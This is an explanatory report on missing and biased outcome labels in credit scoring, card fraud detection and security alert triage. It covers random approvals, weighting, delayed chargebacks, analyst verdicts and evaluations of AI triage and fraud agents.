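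Other measures of fairness, such as the approval rate among people who would repay, depend on outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a measure calculated from accepted applicants misses any disparity among those the lender rejected. The paper estimates the rejected applicants' outcomes with a prediction model, which has the same problems as reject inference.

A lender's decisions can also change who applies later and what their applications look like. If its model gives higher scores for low card balances, some applicants will pay off debt and become safer, while others will move the debt somewhere the lender can't see. When a lender has every outcome, repeated retraining can settle on a stable model, one that is still the best fit after applicants have reacted to it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves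 that retraining only on accepted applicants can end up arbitrarily far from that model.

The proof uses a very simple case in which applicants don't even react. In loan terms, every applicant would repay, and nine in ten are type A while the rest are type B. The model has one adjustable number, and raising it gives type B a higher score and type A a lower one. With complete data, the best setting is zero, which treats everyone alike. But if the lender starts slightly above zero, it accepts only type B, sees all of them repay, and raises the number as far as it will go. The lender grows more confident in refusing type A, even though they are 90% of the applicants and would all have repaid.

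Valdrighi and colleagues instead keep the refused applicants in the training data and assume the worst about them, within known limits. If the true chance of repayment for someone with characteristics $X$ is between $l(X)$ and $u(X)$, and $O$ is 1 for accepted applicants, then for a standard linear model one round of this training lands within

$$\frac{R}{\gamma}\,E\big[(1-O)\,(u(X)-l(X))\big]$$

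of the model that complete data would have produced. Here $R$ limits how large the applicants' recorded values can be, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum. If the lender refuses 30% of applicants and knows nothing about them, the expectation is 0.30. If it knows each one's chance of repayment to within ten percentage points, the expectation is 0.03. In a lending experiment, the method nearly matched training on complete outcomes. A lender still has to get those limits from somewhere, and the most dependable source is a sample of refused applicants.

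### Approving some refusals by lot

A lender can create such a sample by putting refused applications into a draw and approving the winners. Any unrecorded reasons for the refusals then stop mattering, because the draw ignores them. To estimate a default rate $r$ to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence, the lender needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,r(1-r)}{m^2}$$

approvals. For a default rate of 20% and a margin of 5 percentage points, $n$ is 246. Of those borrowers, about 197 would repay and 49 would default. If a default costs ten times the profit on a good loan, the lender earns the profit on 197 good loans and loses the equivalent of 492, so the exercise costs it about 295 good loans' profit.

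This number hardly depends on how many people the lender refuses. At the German bank, 246 random approvals out of 5,780 refusals would have narrowed the 59-point range for all applicants to less than eight points. For the same reason, a large lender can afford random approvals much more easily than a small one. In the earlier example, the lender earned $315g$ per thousand applicants, where $g$ is the profit on a good loan. With 20,000 applicants a year, it would refuse 6,000 and earn $6{,}300g$, so 246 random approvals would cost just under 5% of its profit. With 1,000 applicants, approving 5% of the refusals would mean 15 loans and cost about 6% of profit, but the margin of error would be 20 points.

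That is more than the "almost no cost" that Scarone and Baeza-Yates found for approving 2% to 5% of refusals. The difference comes partly from the assumption that one default loses as much as ten good loans earn, and partly from the different aims, since noticing that a model has stopped catching defaulters takes less data than measuring a default rate precisely.

An even draw may also spend money on an estimate that wouldn't change any decision. When a default costs ten times the profit on a good loan, lending breaks even at a default rate of 9.1%. An estimate of 20%, give or take five, only confirms that the lender should not approve the whole refused group. It would be more useful to test applicants just below the cut-off, who default at 8% in the earlier example. Lending to 246 of them would earn the lender about $30g$ on average, but showing that their default rate is below 9.1% would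 take roughly 2,400 loans.

The lender can sample these applicants more heavily and correct for it afterwards. This correction is *inverse-probability weighting*, which counts each sampled case as one divided by its chance of selection. If $N$ is the number of refused applicants, $\pi_i$ is the chance that applicant $i$ wins the draw, and $y_i$ is 1 if they default, the estimated default rate is

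$$\hat r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose 2,000 of the 6,000 refused applicants are near the cut-off and 4,000 are well below it, with default rates of 8% and 26%.

| | Chance of approval | Approved | Defaults | Weight | Weighted defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cut-off | 1 in 10 | 200 | 16 | 10 | 160 |
| Well below it | 1 in 80 | 50 | 13 | 80 | 1,040 |
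| Total | | 250 | 29 | | 1,200 |

The weighted total of 1,200 defaults out of 6,000 gives the correct rate of 20%, whereas the unweighted count of 29 defaults in 250 loans would give 11.6%. This design costs about $69g$ instead of $295g$, but the margin of error grows from 5 percentage points to about 8 because each of the 50 riskier borrowers represents 80 people. *Hidden Tails* makes the choice more formally by ranking missing outcomes by how much uncertainty about large losses each would remove per unit of cost.

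The formula resembles the reweighting that lenders use for reject inference. With a random draw, though, the lender sets the chances of approval itself, so it doesn't have to estimate them from past decisions and hope that it recorded every reason for a refusal. It loses this advantage if staff can quietly veto some of the applicants drawn. The lender also needs to repeat the draw because applicants change over time, and it has to wait as long for these outcomes as for any others.

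### Reopening closed alerts

Security teams can recover missing outcomes more easily than lenders can. A refused loan has no repayment record, but when an analyst closes an alert, an attack either has or hasn't happened, and a second review may reveal which. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (Kamat, 2026) draws a similar contrast between refused borrowers and cryptocurrency tokens that a trading system declines to buy, whose prices anyone can still follow.

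Suppose the team reopens 3,000 closed alerts at random and finds no attacks. If a share $p$ of all closed alerts were attacks, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. At $p=0.1\%$, that is just under 5%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one closed alert in a thousand was an attack. When a sample of $n$ alerts contains no attacks, the 95% upper limit is about $3/n$. If the team had found one attack, the limit would have been 0.16%.

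Even a rate below 0.1% may not be reassuring, since it allows for nearly 500 missed attacks in 500,000 closed alerts. The calculation also assumes that the second look catches every attack. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The team could check suspicious-looking alerts more often and weight the results, but then a single attack found among the rarely checked alerts could dominate the estimate, because it would count as a thousand attacks if each of those alerts had a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection.

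### Is it right to approve people at random?

Reopening an alert takes analysts' time and may intrude on some employees' privacy. Random lending can hurt the people it selects. At Monedo, about 530 more of the randomly approved borrowers fell at least three months behind than would have at the usual customers' rate. These borrowers may face late fees, debt collectors and damaged credit records because of loans the lender would normally have refused.

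One argument for random approval is that refusals also do harm, and nobody can correct mistaken refusals without evidence. In the thousand-applicant example, four in five of the refused applicants would have repaid. But that doesn't help the one in five who would default, and the argument is weak where most of the borrowers default, as they did at Monedo. A lender can limit the harm by making the loans small, waiving late fees and excluding applicants who are already deep in debt. Each safeguard also makes the sample less informative. For example, people may repay a small loan when they would have defaulted on the one they asked for.

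Defendants with identical files can already get different answers by chance, depending on whether they come before a judge who releases 70% of people or one who releases 90%. A random draw may also seem unfair for this reason, but its odds are known and it only turns refusals into approvals. Consent is harder to arrange. The lender could tell applicants about the draw and let them opt in, but those who do may be unusually desperate or unusually confident, and the results would then apply only to people like them.

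The law also limits random lending. The European Union's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive allows a lender to grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the repayments, and US mortgage rules require a good-faith judgment that the borrower can repay. Choosing at random from all refused applicants could break such rules. Choosing only from those who can probably repay, but whom the lender refuses because the expected profit is too low, looks much easier to defend. For example, if a lender breaks even at a default rate of 9.1%, it would expect to lose money on an applicant with an 85% chance of repaying, even though that applicant is likely to repay.

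Other laws strengthen the case for collecting the missing outcomes. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, including software that scores people's creditworthiness, to be appropriately accurate. In US employment law, a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests. Liu and colleagues point out that assessments of accuracy or of alternatives may be wrong if they use only data on the people an organisation selected.

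The arguments for random checks are weakest where a mistake would hurt someone who had no part in the decision. Releasing defendants at random would put possible victims at risk without their consent, so bail researchers rely on existing differences in leniency between judges. If a lender excludes some applicants from random selection for legal or ethical reasons, its estimates will not cover them.

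## How do fraud teams combine quick investigator labels with late disputes?

Random checks are harder to arrange in card fraud because an investigator who calls a cardholder about an ordinary purchase has less time for suspicious ones. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) expect that investigators would ignore requests to make such calls. But fraud teams have one advantage over lenders. Most payments go through, so the cardholder may still report a missed fraud weeks later.

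### From payment to label

The system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe resembles the one their industrial partner uses. When someone tries to pay, automatic checks first confirm that the PIN is correct, the card is active, and the payment is within the balance and spending limit. Blocking rules, which investigators write by hand, then stop obvious fraud. A rule might refuse any online payment to an unsecured website. These rules have to work in real time and raise very few false alarms.

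The system authorises every payment that passes, then keeps examining it. It compares the payment with the cardholder's habits, such as their average spending and the location of their last purchase. Handwritten scoring rules and a statistical model each turn this information into a fraud score. One example rule scores a payment 0.95 if it comes less than an hour after another on a different continent. The riskiest payments become alerts, and investigators have time to check only some of them.

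If a call to the cardholder confirms a fraud, the investigator blocks the card and usually checks its other recent payments, so one call can produce several labels. For all other payments, the company waits to see whether the cardholder finds a payment they didn't make and disputes it. If nobody disputes a payment within a fixed period, the company labels it genuine and uses it to train the model.

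### Two kinds of label

This process gives the company two kinds of labels. *Investigator feedback* covers the recent payments on cards that investigators checked. *Delayed labels* cover every authorised payment, but only after a fixed wait of $\delta$ days. If $\delta$ is seven, at the end of day 20 the company has feedback up to day 20 and a full set of labels up to day 13.

Investigators' feedback is recent but unrepresentative. In the researchers' 2013 data, about 300 of roughly 160,000 daily payments were fraudulent. Investigators who can check 100 cards a day will see almost none of the ordinary payments, and half or more of the payments they check may be fraudulent. A model that learns only from these cases gets good at telling fraud from false alarms, but it may misjudge ordinary payments. Delayed labels cover those payments but may be out of date when they arrive.

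*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes estimates of a model's performance that are only out of date from those that can be biased. An estimate is only out of date if neither the delay nor which labels arrive depends on the model or on the label itself. Investigators' feedback doesn't meet this condition because the model's scores determine whom they call.

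The model's scores also limit what it can learn next. Suppose criminals start making small purchases at petrol stations, and the model gives these payments low scores. No investigator calls those cardholders, so the investigators' feedback contains no examples of the new fraud. The first examples come from disputes. Once the model has learned from these, some of the payments start to reach investigators, whose calls quickly supply more examples.

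### Why pooling the labels does worse

A company could simply train one model on all the labels it has. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead train one model on feedback and another on delayed labels, then combine their scores. If the two models estimate the chance that payment $x$ is fraudulent as $P_F(x)$ and $P_D(x)$, the combined score is

$$P(x)=\alpha P_F(x)+(1-\alpha)P_D(x)$$

with $\alpha=0.5$, a plain average. Because so few payments can become alerts, only those with scores close to 1 qualify. If the cut-off were 0.97, a payment would need at least 0.94 from both models, so either one could keep it off the list.

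Pooling does worse because the delayed labels far outnumber the investigators' feedback. In the group's earlier study, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues pooled 700 investigator labels with 16 days of delayed labels, or about 2.6 million payments. Their model was a random forest, which averages the scores of many decision trees. Because fraud is rare, they trained each tree on all the frauds and an equally large random sample of genuine payments.

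About 56% of the pooled model's alerts were real frauds, so roughly 300 of the 700 investigator labels were false alarms. Each tree was trained on about 5,000 genuine payments drawn from 2.6 million, which would include fewer than one of those 300 on average. Yet those 300 are the genuine payments that look most like fraud, and a model must be trained on such examples to avoid repeating its false alarms. Training the two models separately raised the share of correct alerts from 56% to 70% on the same data.

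### The test on 76 million payments

The 2017 study used 432 days of online payments, with 21.8 million from September 2013 to January 2014 and 54.8 million from August 2014 to May 2015. Each day, every model selected the 100 cards it rated most suspicious and received the labels for their recent payments. Labels for all other payments arrived after seven days. The feedback model trained on 15 days of feedback, and the delayed model trained on eight days of delayed labels.

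| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked, 2013–14 | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked, 2014–15 | AUC, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both streams, in separate models | 35 | 37 | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 32 | 32 | 0.87 |
| All payments, with no delay | 25 | 30 | 0.96 |
| Both streams, pooled | 22 | 25 | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 21 | 25 | 0.94 |

Combining separate models found 12 or 13 more stolen cards per 100 calls than pooling did. Precision is higher when measured by payment than by card (77% versus 61% in the later data), because one stolen card often accounts for several alerts.

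The middle row shows an ideal that no company could achieve, in which investigators correctly label every payment straight away. That model had the best AUC, meaning it ranked payments best overall, but surprisingly it found fewer stolen cards than the model that used only feedback. Most of the ideal model's training examples were ordinary payments that no investigator would need to look at. The comparison is a little unfair, since the ideal model trained on seven days of payments and the feedback model on 15. Still, it suggests that an unrepresentative sample can be better training data when the model mainly has to sort out the same kind of difficult cases.

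This also explains why a standard correction made detection worse. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues reweighted the feedback, much as lenders reweight approved applicants, the number of stolen cards per 100 fell from 32 to 26 in the later data and to 25 in the earlier data. The correction gives the least weight to the payments most likely to be checked, which are also the most likely to be fraudulent and therefore the most useful examples. It did work when the researchers drew the training payments at random from those above €500.

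The separate models also lost less precision when the data changed. When the researchers joined months from different times of year to create a sudden shift, card precision fell by 7.7% for the combined model and 12.5% for the delayed one. More elaborate ways of setting $\alpha$ brought almost no benefit. Even choosing the best value each day with hindsight barely improved precision, and those values averaged 0.52.

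All these results come from replaying stored payments. The simulated investigators always gave the label on file, so they never made a mistake, and every dispute arrived exactly on time.

### Disputes that take months

Real disputes are much slower than that. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long fraud chargebacks took to reach the payment company Ant International. A chargeback is a payment that the cardholder's bank claims back after a dispute. Of the chargebacks on payments from April and May 2026, 64% arrived within 30 days, 85% within 60, 94% within 90 and 99% within 120. These figures count only chargebacks on record by late October, so the true shares may be slightly lower.

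If Ant labeled every undisputed payment genuine after 30 days, more than a third of the frauds eventually reported to it would be mislabeled in the training data. A seven-day wait would mislabel even more. The card's issuer may learn of a fraud sooner, because it hears from the cardholder before the paperwork starts. Even so, Solozobov estimates that confirming a suspected problem with a fraud model can take six months or longer once other operational delays are included.

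Late labels can also make a good model look bad. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a fraud detector that flagged accounts before they appeared on the list of known fraudsters. The paper reports that all 20 accounts its researchers followed up had since been deactivated, many of them in later fraud cases. A test on the day of the alert would have counted these accounts as false alarms.

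### Labels that stay wrong

Some frauds never lead to a dispute. If 30 of a day's 300 frauds go unreported, they make up only 0.02% of the payments recorded as genuine, so they hardly affect what the model learns about genuine payments in general. But if cardholders mostly overlook small amounts, the model will learn that small payments are safer than they are, and fraudsters can exploit that.

A simulation can show how misleading such silence is, because its designers know the truth. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on simulated company data, includes a task in which the agent has to find delivery couriers who steal orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built a model from the company's treatment of 659 couriers whom its risk software had previously warned. The software had deactivated 203 of them, and 199 of those were thieves. But 254 of the 456 it had never deactivated were thieves too.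 The model reached an AUC of 0.932, but this measured agreement with labels drawn from the company's past deactivations and confirmed theft cases. The agent noted that these labels were only proxies.

The opposite mistake happens when a cardholder disputes a genuine payment. They may have forgotten the purchase, failed to recognise the shop's name on the statement, or lied to get their money back. Even a low rate of false disputes matters because there are so many genuine payments. If one genuine payment in 10,000 led to a false dispute, the company would wrongly record 16 payments a day as fraud, alongside the 270 real frauds that cardholders report. A call from an investigator might clear up a forgotten purchase, but a dishonest cardholder can repeat the lie by phone.

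### Payments that never happened

Blocked payments, like refused loans, never get an outcome. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* studies a language model that writes the reward for a fraud-blocking system. The study's training data from eBay contained 3.91 million blocked payments and only 2.06 million approved ones.

The researchers expected the language model to compare old and new risk scores. For example, a high old score and a low new one would suggest that eBay had blocked an honest customer. They gave the model 14 pieces of evidence, but the reward it produced used only two, the newest score and the type of buyer. The fraud-blocking system already uses the newest scores in its decisions. So for blocked payments, the reward mostly trains the system to act on a score it already has, and adds no new evidence about whether the payment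 was fraudulent.

The extra training still seemed to help on average, but not in every comparison. In all four test months, the system was more precise than one trained only on approved payments when it had to catch 80% of fraud by value. At 90%, it was less precise in three of the four. The test could count only payments with known outcomes, so it can't show whether honest customers whom eBay used to block would now get through. It also used chargebacks recorded by 1 September for payments made up to 31 July. If eBay's chargebacks arrive as slowly as Ant's, about a third of the chargebacks for late July payments were missing.

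*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) addresses the same imbalance with a system that learns from its errors every week. A language model rates each payment from 1 to 5 and blocks anything rated 4 or 5. A second language model reviews the mistakes found so far and suggests rules for changing some 3s to blocks and some 4s to approvals. Ordinary software accepts only the rules that past outcomes support.

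Missed fraud provides direct evidence for the first kind of rule. For the second, the researchers use payments rated 3 that went through as stand-ins for blocked payments rated 4. Lenders make the same kind of assumption when they extrapolate from approved applicants. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the weekly rules increased the share of fraud caught by 7.3 percentage points and the share of stolen money caught by 19.3 points, while the share of payments blocked stayed at about 6%.

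The check on each rule was essential. When the language model instead kept unverified notes on its past mistakes, it blocked 15% of payments. A version using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 blocked 41%. But the test assumed that outcomes arrive within two weeks. At a company with Ant's delays, most of the evidence for new rules would arrive later than that.

### What AI changes

Newer models can sometimes detect a fraud before any labels exist. In one week of Tan and colleagues' data, criminals carried out 206 similar low-value frauds. The language model, which compares each payment with the customer's recent history, had seen no labelled examples of the attack, but its detection rate was 38 percentage points higher than a conventional model's. Regular retraining raised the conventional model's rate by only nine points because the labels came too late.

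Other models need fewer labels. Han and colleagues first trained a model on 24.5 million payment histories with no fraud labels, by having it match the start of each history to what happened next. They then fine-tuned it for a digital wallet business using 76 known frauds. Limited to flagging 0.5% of payments, it caught 28% of the fraud, while the same network without the first stage caught 10% even when trained on all 732 known frauds. The researchers used another 807 known frauds to choose settings for both models, so a new business with only 76 could not expect quite the same result. Across the businesses where Ant now uses the system, losses are 38% lower than under the previous system.

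Companies are also starting to automate the investigator's job, which could change the feedback. *FAA Framework* (2025) uses language models to investigate credit card alerts, and notes that investigation results usually go back into the detection system as new rules or training data. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the framework's tests covered 500 investigations but focused on the agents' evidence recovery and consistency of reasoning. Tests with that focus can miss errors, because an agent can recover the evidence and reason consistently but still reach the wrong verdict.

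Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, used simulated payments to check a language model's verdicts against the truth. The language model investigated cases that a conventional model could not classify confidently. It could look up the transaction, the conventional model's score and the reasons for it, links between accounts, and similar past cases. On a sample with equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments, the language model was right 65.0% of the time, while applying a cut-off to the conventional model's score was right 71.7% of the time. When the two disagreed, the language model had usually replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and it gave a coherent explanation each time.

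This is one small test on artificial data, and a stronger model might do better. But the agent also lacked the cardholder's answer. An AI that only rereads the file gives a second opinion on the same evidence. If its verdicts enter the training data, they may repeat the first model's mistakes or add new ones, and they will look the same as labels based on a phone call to the cardholder. An AI that contacted cardholders would avoid much of this problem.

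Late labels limit what a company can know about how its software is performing today, however good the software becomes. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past labels alone can't guarantee that today's automatic approvals are safe, because the same records could exist whether none or all of those payments were fraudulent. To get a guarantee, a company also has to assume some limit on how fast fraud can change.

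Deng's method makes a cautious estimate of the fraud rate from randomly checked payments, then adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. Suppose the company accepts a fraud rate of up to 1% among automatic approvals, and the estimate from checks that are 45 days old on average is no more than 0.4%. If the rate can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points a day, the total is 0.85% and the software may approve these payments by itself. If the rate can rise twice as fast, the total is 1.3% and the payments go to an analyst.

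In tests on three public datasets with simulated checks, this method let software decide 67% to 84% of cases, but the tests assumed that fraud never changes. More checks allow more automation until they take more of the analysts' time than they save.

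## What does a closed security alert say about whether there was an attack?

A card company that hears nothing about a payment for four months can be fairly confident that the payment was genuine, because most cardholders eventually notice a theft. Silence after a closed security alert is weaker evidence that there was no attack, because intruders try not to be noticed.

Monitoring software raises an alert when activity matches one of its rules, for example when one machine contacts hundreds of others within seconds. If a junior analyst closes an alert at the first review, known as *triage*, it may never get another review.

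### Four kinds of alert

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, distinguish four things that an alert can be.

| Kind of alert | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True attack | An attacker got in or caused damage | Someone logs in with a stolen password and copies files |
| Failed attempt | An attacker tried and got nowhere | An outsider scans the network for weak points and finds none |
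| Benign trigger | The rule matched correctly, but the activity had a legitimate reason | The organisation's own scanner looks for weak points |
| False alarm | The rule mistook harmless activity for an attack | An image's file name happens to contain a suspicious word |

Analysts often use "false positive" for much more than false alarms. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven operations centres. One interviewee said that 99% of the alarms at their centre were false positives. The researchers concluded that most of these were benign triggers, so the software was working as intended.

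Even careful definitions leave some cases unclear. One company sold an item called a "drop table", apparently a folding side table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command for deleting data. Alahmadi and colleagues discuss this case alongside benign triggers, since the rule matched the words it was written to detect. But it could equally be called a false alarm, because nobody had sent a database command.

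Some security centres don't distinguish false alarms from failed attacks when they close an alert. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial centre whose junior analysts had only two labels, "attack" and "not attack". "Not attack" covered false alarms, harmless scans, minor policy violations and failed attacks on machines exposed to the internet.

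The team can't tell from a merged label what to do next. A false alarm calls for a better rule and a benign trigger calls for an exception covering one machine or activity, while a failed attempt may be an early warning. A model trained on the merged label could learn that scans are safe because analysts usually close the alerts they trigger. But Yang and colleagues point out that labelling all failed attempts as malicious might make the model raise even more alerts that nobody needs to act on.

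### Four years of alerts at one centre

Yang and colleagues counted these alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility at the University of Illinois. They obtained 115.6 million alerts that the center's network monitoring raised between 2018 and 2022, and reports on 227 successful attacks confirmed over 20 years. The monitoring raised an average of about 134,000 alerts a day up to August 2020 and just under 25,000 a day from December 2020, when the data resume after a gap.

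In the later period, software handled 45% of the alerts, mostly by blocking the address responsible. That left 13,764 a day for a team of nine. At one minute per alert, each person would have needed more than 25 hours a day to read their share. Many of the alerts that nobody escalated therefore can't have been judged individually by a person.

| Kind of alert | Number, December 2020 to July 2022 | Share |
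|---|---|---|
| True attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The researchers removed the benign alerts from those that were blocked automatically and treated the rest as failed attempts. To find benign triggers, they wrote rules with two of the centre's analysts and counted only clear cases. The unknown alerts could include more failed attempts and benign triggers, as well as false alarms and attacks that the team missed. The 0.01% is therefore the share of alerts tied to *known* attacks.

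Almost all of those 1,114 alerts came from one break-in; the other two known attacks in this period produced only 13. In November 2021, an attacker got into a database server through an account with no password, and the server then set off 1,100 of the 1,101 alerts tied to this attack. The first alert came only after the break-in, when the attacker used the server to scan 250 outside machines. An analyst recognised the problem about three and a half hours later. An attacker who had avoided such conspicuous activity would have been much harder to find.

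The same attacker had scanned the centre on five days about a month earlier, raising five alerts. An analyst who closed those as failed attempts would have been right at the time.

Eleven of the 227 attacks happened during the years the alert data cover. Even perfect triage of the network alerts would have missed four of these eleven. In all four, the attacker had taken over a legitimate user's account. Account holders noticed two of them, and the centre learned of the other two from other people or tools.

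These figures come from a single site with an unusually open network, where connections from unfamiliar places are normal because researchers log in from around the world. They also leave out alerts from security software on individual machines. A bank with a closed network could have very different proportions. The 0.01% depends on only three attacks, so one more break-in that set off as many alerts as the database attack would have doubled it.

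### Ten alerts in 100,000

At a rate of 0.01%, about 10 of every 100,000 alerts come from a true attack. A system that closes every alert is therefore right 99.99% of the time but misses every attack.

Let $\pi$ be the share of alerts that come from true attacks, $s$ the share of those that an analyst escalates, and $c$ the share of all other alerts that the analyst closes. The chance that a closed alert was a true attack is

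$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{closed})=\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)c}$$

The table compares two hypothetical analysts, who each close 99% of the alerts that don't come from attacks, with a system that closes every alert.

| Who decides | Attack alerts missed, out of 10 | Correct verdicts | Chance that a closed alert was an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful analyst | 1 | 99.0% | 1 in 99,000 |
| Careless analyst | 5 | 99.0% | 1 in 20,000 |
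| System that closes everything | 10 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |

The careless analyst misses five times as many attack alerts, but the two analysts' accuracy differs by only 0.004 percentage points. In every row, a closed alert is very probably harmless, mainly because almost all alerts are harmless. Reopening 3,000 closed alerts at random, as in the earlier example, would probably find no missed attacks from either analyst.

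Measured performance also depends on whether a team counts alerts or attacks. At the Illinois centre, a system that caught only the database break-in would have escalated 98.8% of the attack alerts from the later period but missed two of the three attacks. Conversely, an analyst could have closed 1,100 of the alerts from that break-in and still caught it by escalating the last one.

### What analysts' verdicts are worth

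Analysts have reasons to close or escalate alerts that have little to do with whether there was an attack. Some centres judge staff by how many tickets they close. Companies that monitor other firms' networks have an incentive to escalate instead. Alahmadi and colleagues heard that analysts at these companies report many doubtful alarms to customers to be safe, because missing an attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. Different centres could therefore reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

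Analysts may also lack the facts that would show an alert is benign. One interviewee's team investigated a flood of unusual traffic, then learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. At centres with government customers, some analysts aren't allowed to see diagrams of the networks they protect.

Kersten and colleagues watched five junior analysts, interns with about three months' experience, who talked through their reasoning as they worked. The researchers combined 178 real "not attack" alerts with 22 alerts from ten attacks they had injected into the monitoring data. Two analysts investigated each alert, for a total of 400 investigations. The median investigation took eight steps for an attack alert and four for the others.

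Some of this difference is reasonable. In 24 investigations, analysts closed an alert because a "404" response showed that the requested page did not exist, so the suspicious download could not have happened. But analysts looked for related or earlier alerts in only 48% of investigations, and they often relied on remembering that an alert was common. That is risky if an attacker sets off an alert that analysts are used to closing.

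The researchers then gave four other interns a tool that listed the kinds of evidence to check. Over 36 investigations, the share in which analysts considered related or earlier alerts rose to 89%. The study measured how people investigated, so it doesn't show how many attacks the tool would help them catch.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested analysts' accuracy directly. Twelve full-time analysts at a European security operations centre had 30 minutes to judge six real cases from their own workplace and explain each decision. They got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83%), but only 22 of the 57 explanations they gave for correct decisions identified the actual cause.

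In one case, a firewall rule for software developers had produced harmless alerts. Eleven analysts correctly called the case a false positive, but only one explained why. Some said that it simply felt normal. More experienced or more confident analysts did not reliably give better explanations. Some analysts may have understood more than they wrote, since the exercise was short and they had little practice writing explanations.

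Two of the six cases were real threats. Analysts wrongly dismissed them in 4 of 24 decisions and left one blank. They might do worse when threats are much rarer than in this test, or better when they can consult colleagues, which the test did not allow.

The study also shows how hard it is to establish the right answer. Its main table lists a case involving Windows connection checks as a "trivial" false positive. But according to a footnote, the machine should never have produced this traffic, and the case was "a true alarm". If the footnote is right, the analysts' accuracy falls from 83% to 75%, because nine of the twelve had called the case a false positive.

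Centres also differ in what they count as an attack. In both real threats, security software had already blocked the connection or quarantined the file. Moosmann and colleagues counted these cases as true positives, whereas the centre that Kersten and colleagues studied labelled alerts about unsuccessful malware "not attack". An analyst who wrote "action was prevented, it is OK" might have been following a policy that would be reasonable at another centre.

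### AI agents scored against analysts

AI triage tools often learn from these verdicts. *CORTEX* (2025), which presents a team of AI agents for triage, describes an earlier system, AACT, that imitates analysts to close harmless alerts automatically. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes another system that learns from rewards based on analysts' decisions.

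Researchers often use verdicts to grade the tools too. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) tested three models on 74,909 alerts from a working centre. The analysts there had labelled 50.3% of the alerts as threats, more than 400 a day. These can't all have been successful break-ins, so "threat" here must mean something closer to "worth escalating".

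In the main test, each model picked 32 groups of similar alerts to escalate. The best model picked no alerts that analysts had marked "benign." But the monitoring software assigns every alert a category, and that category alone predicted the analysts' verdicts with an AUC of 0.995. The best model's training also began with a reward based on these categories. Its perfect score may therefore largely reflect agreement between the analysts and the software.

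That agreement could mean the software is excellent, analysts tend to accept its suggestions, or engineers had tuned its categories to match past verdicts. Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend checking for such a feedback loop before anyone deploys the models. The 0.995 score also needs checking, because a logistic regression that used the category and six other facts scored only 0.798, when it should have done about as well as the category alone.

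Chen and colleagues, whose triage agent also learned from analysts' decisions, expect the agent to become outdated. After deployment, people check a sample of the alerts it has closed, and a single missed threat triggers retraining on recent decisions. Like the recall test described earlier, this check can't reveal mistakes that the agent and the analysts share.

Several smaller studies also rely on human judgment. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 178 manually labelled alerts. A linear classifier, a much simpler model, had the best overall score at separating true from false positives. It had the advantage of training on similar labels, so it could pick up the labellers' habits.

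Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026), in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, tried their own agent on eight tickets at a university and measured how much time it saved. In one case, the agent reported an attack on a database and recommended isolating the machine. When the analyst told it to look at the actual traffic, the agent found a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its name and changed its verdict to a likely false positive. The study did not compare the agent's verdicts with confirmed attacks.

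### AI agents scored against known attacks

When researchers stage an attack, they know which alerts came from it without relying on an analyst's verdict. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack. AI agents saw one alert at a time and had to search the logs for evidence before closing or escalating it. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack.

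Five common ways of organising an agent missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. Agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing had happened, although they might have searched in the wrong place. When searches for surrounding activity found nothing, four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Having agents review their own work made the results worse. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

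The researchers' system, AIDA, missed only 3.1% of attack alerts. One agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides between them, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA escalated 18.4% of all alerts, which implies that it escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

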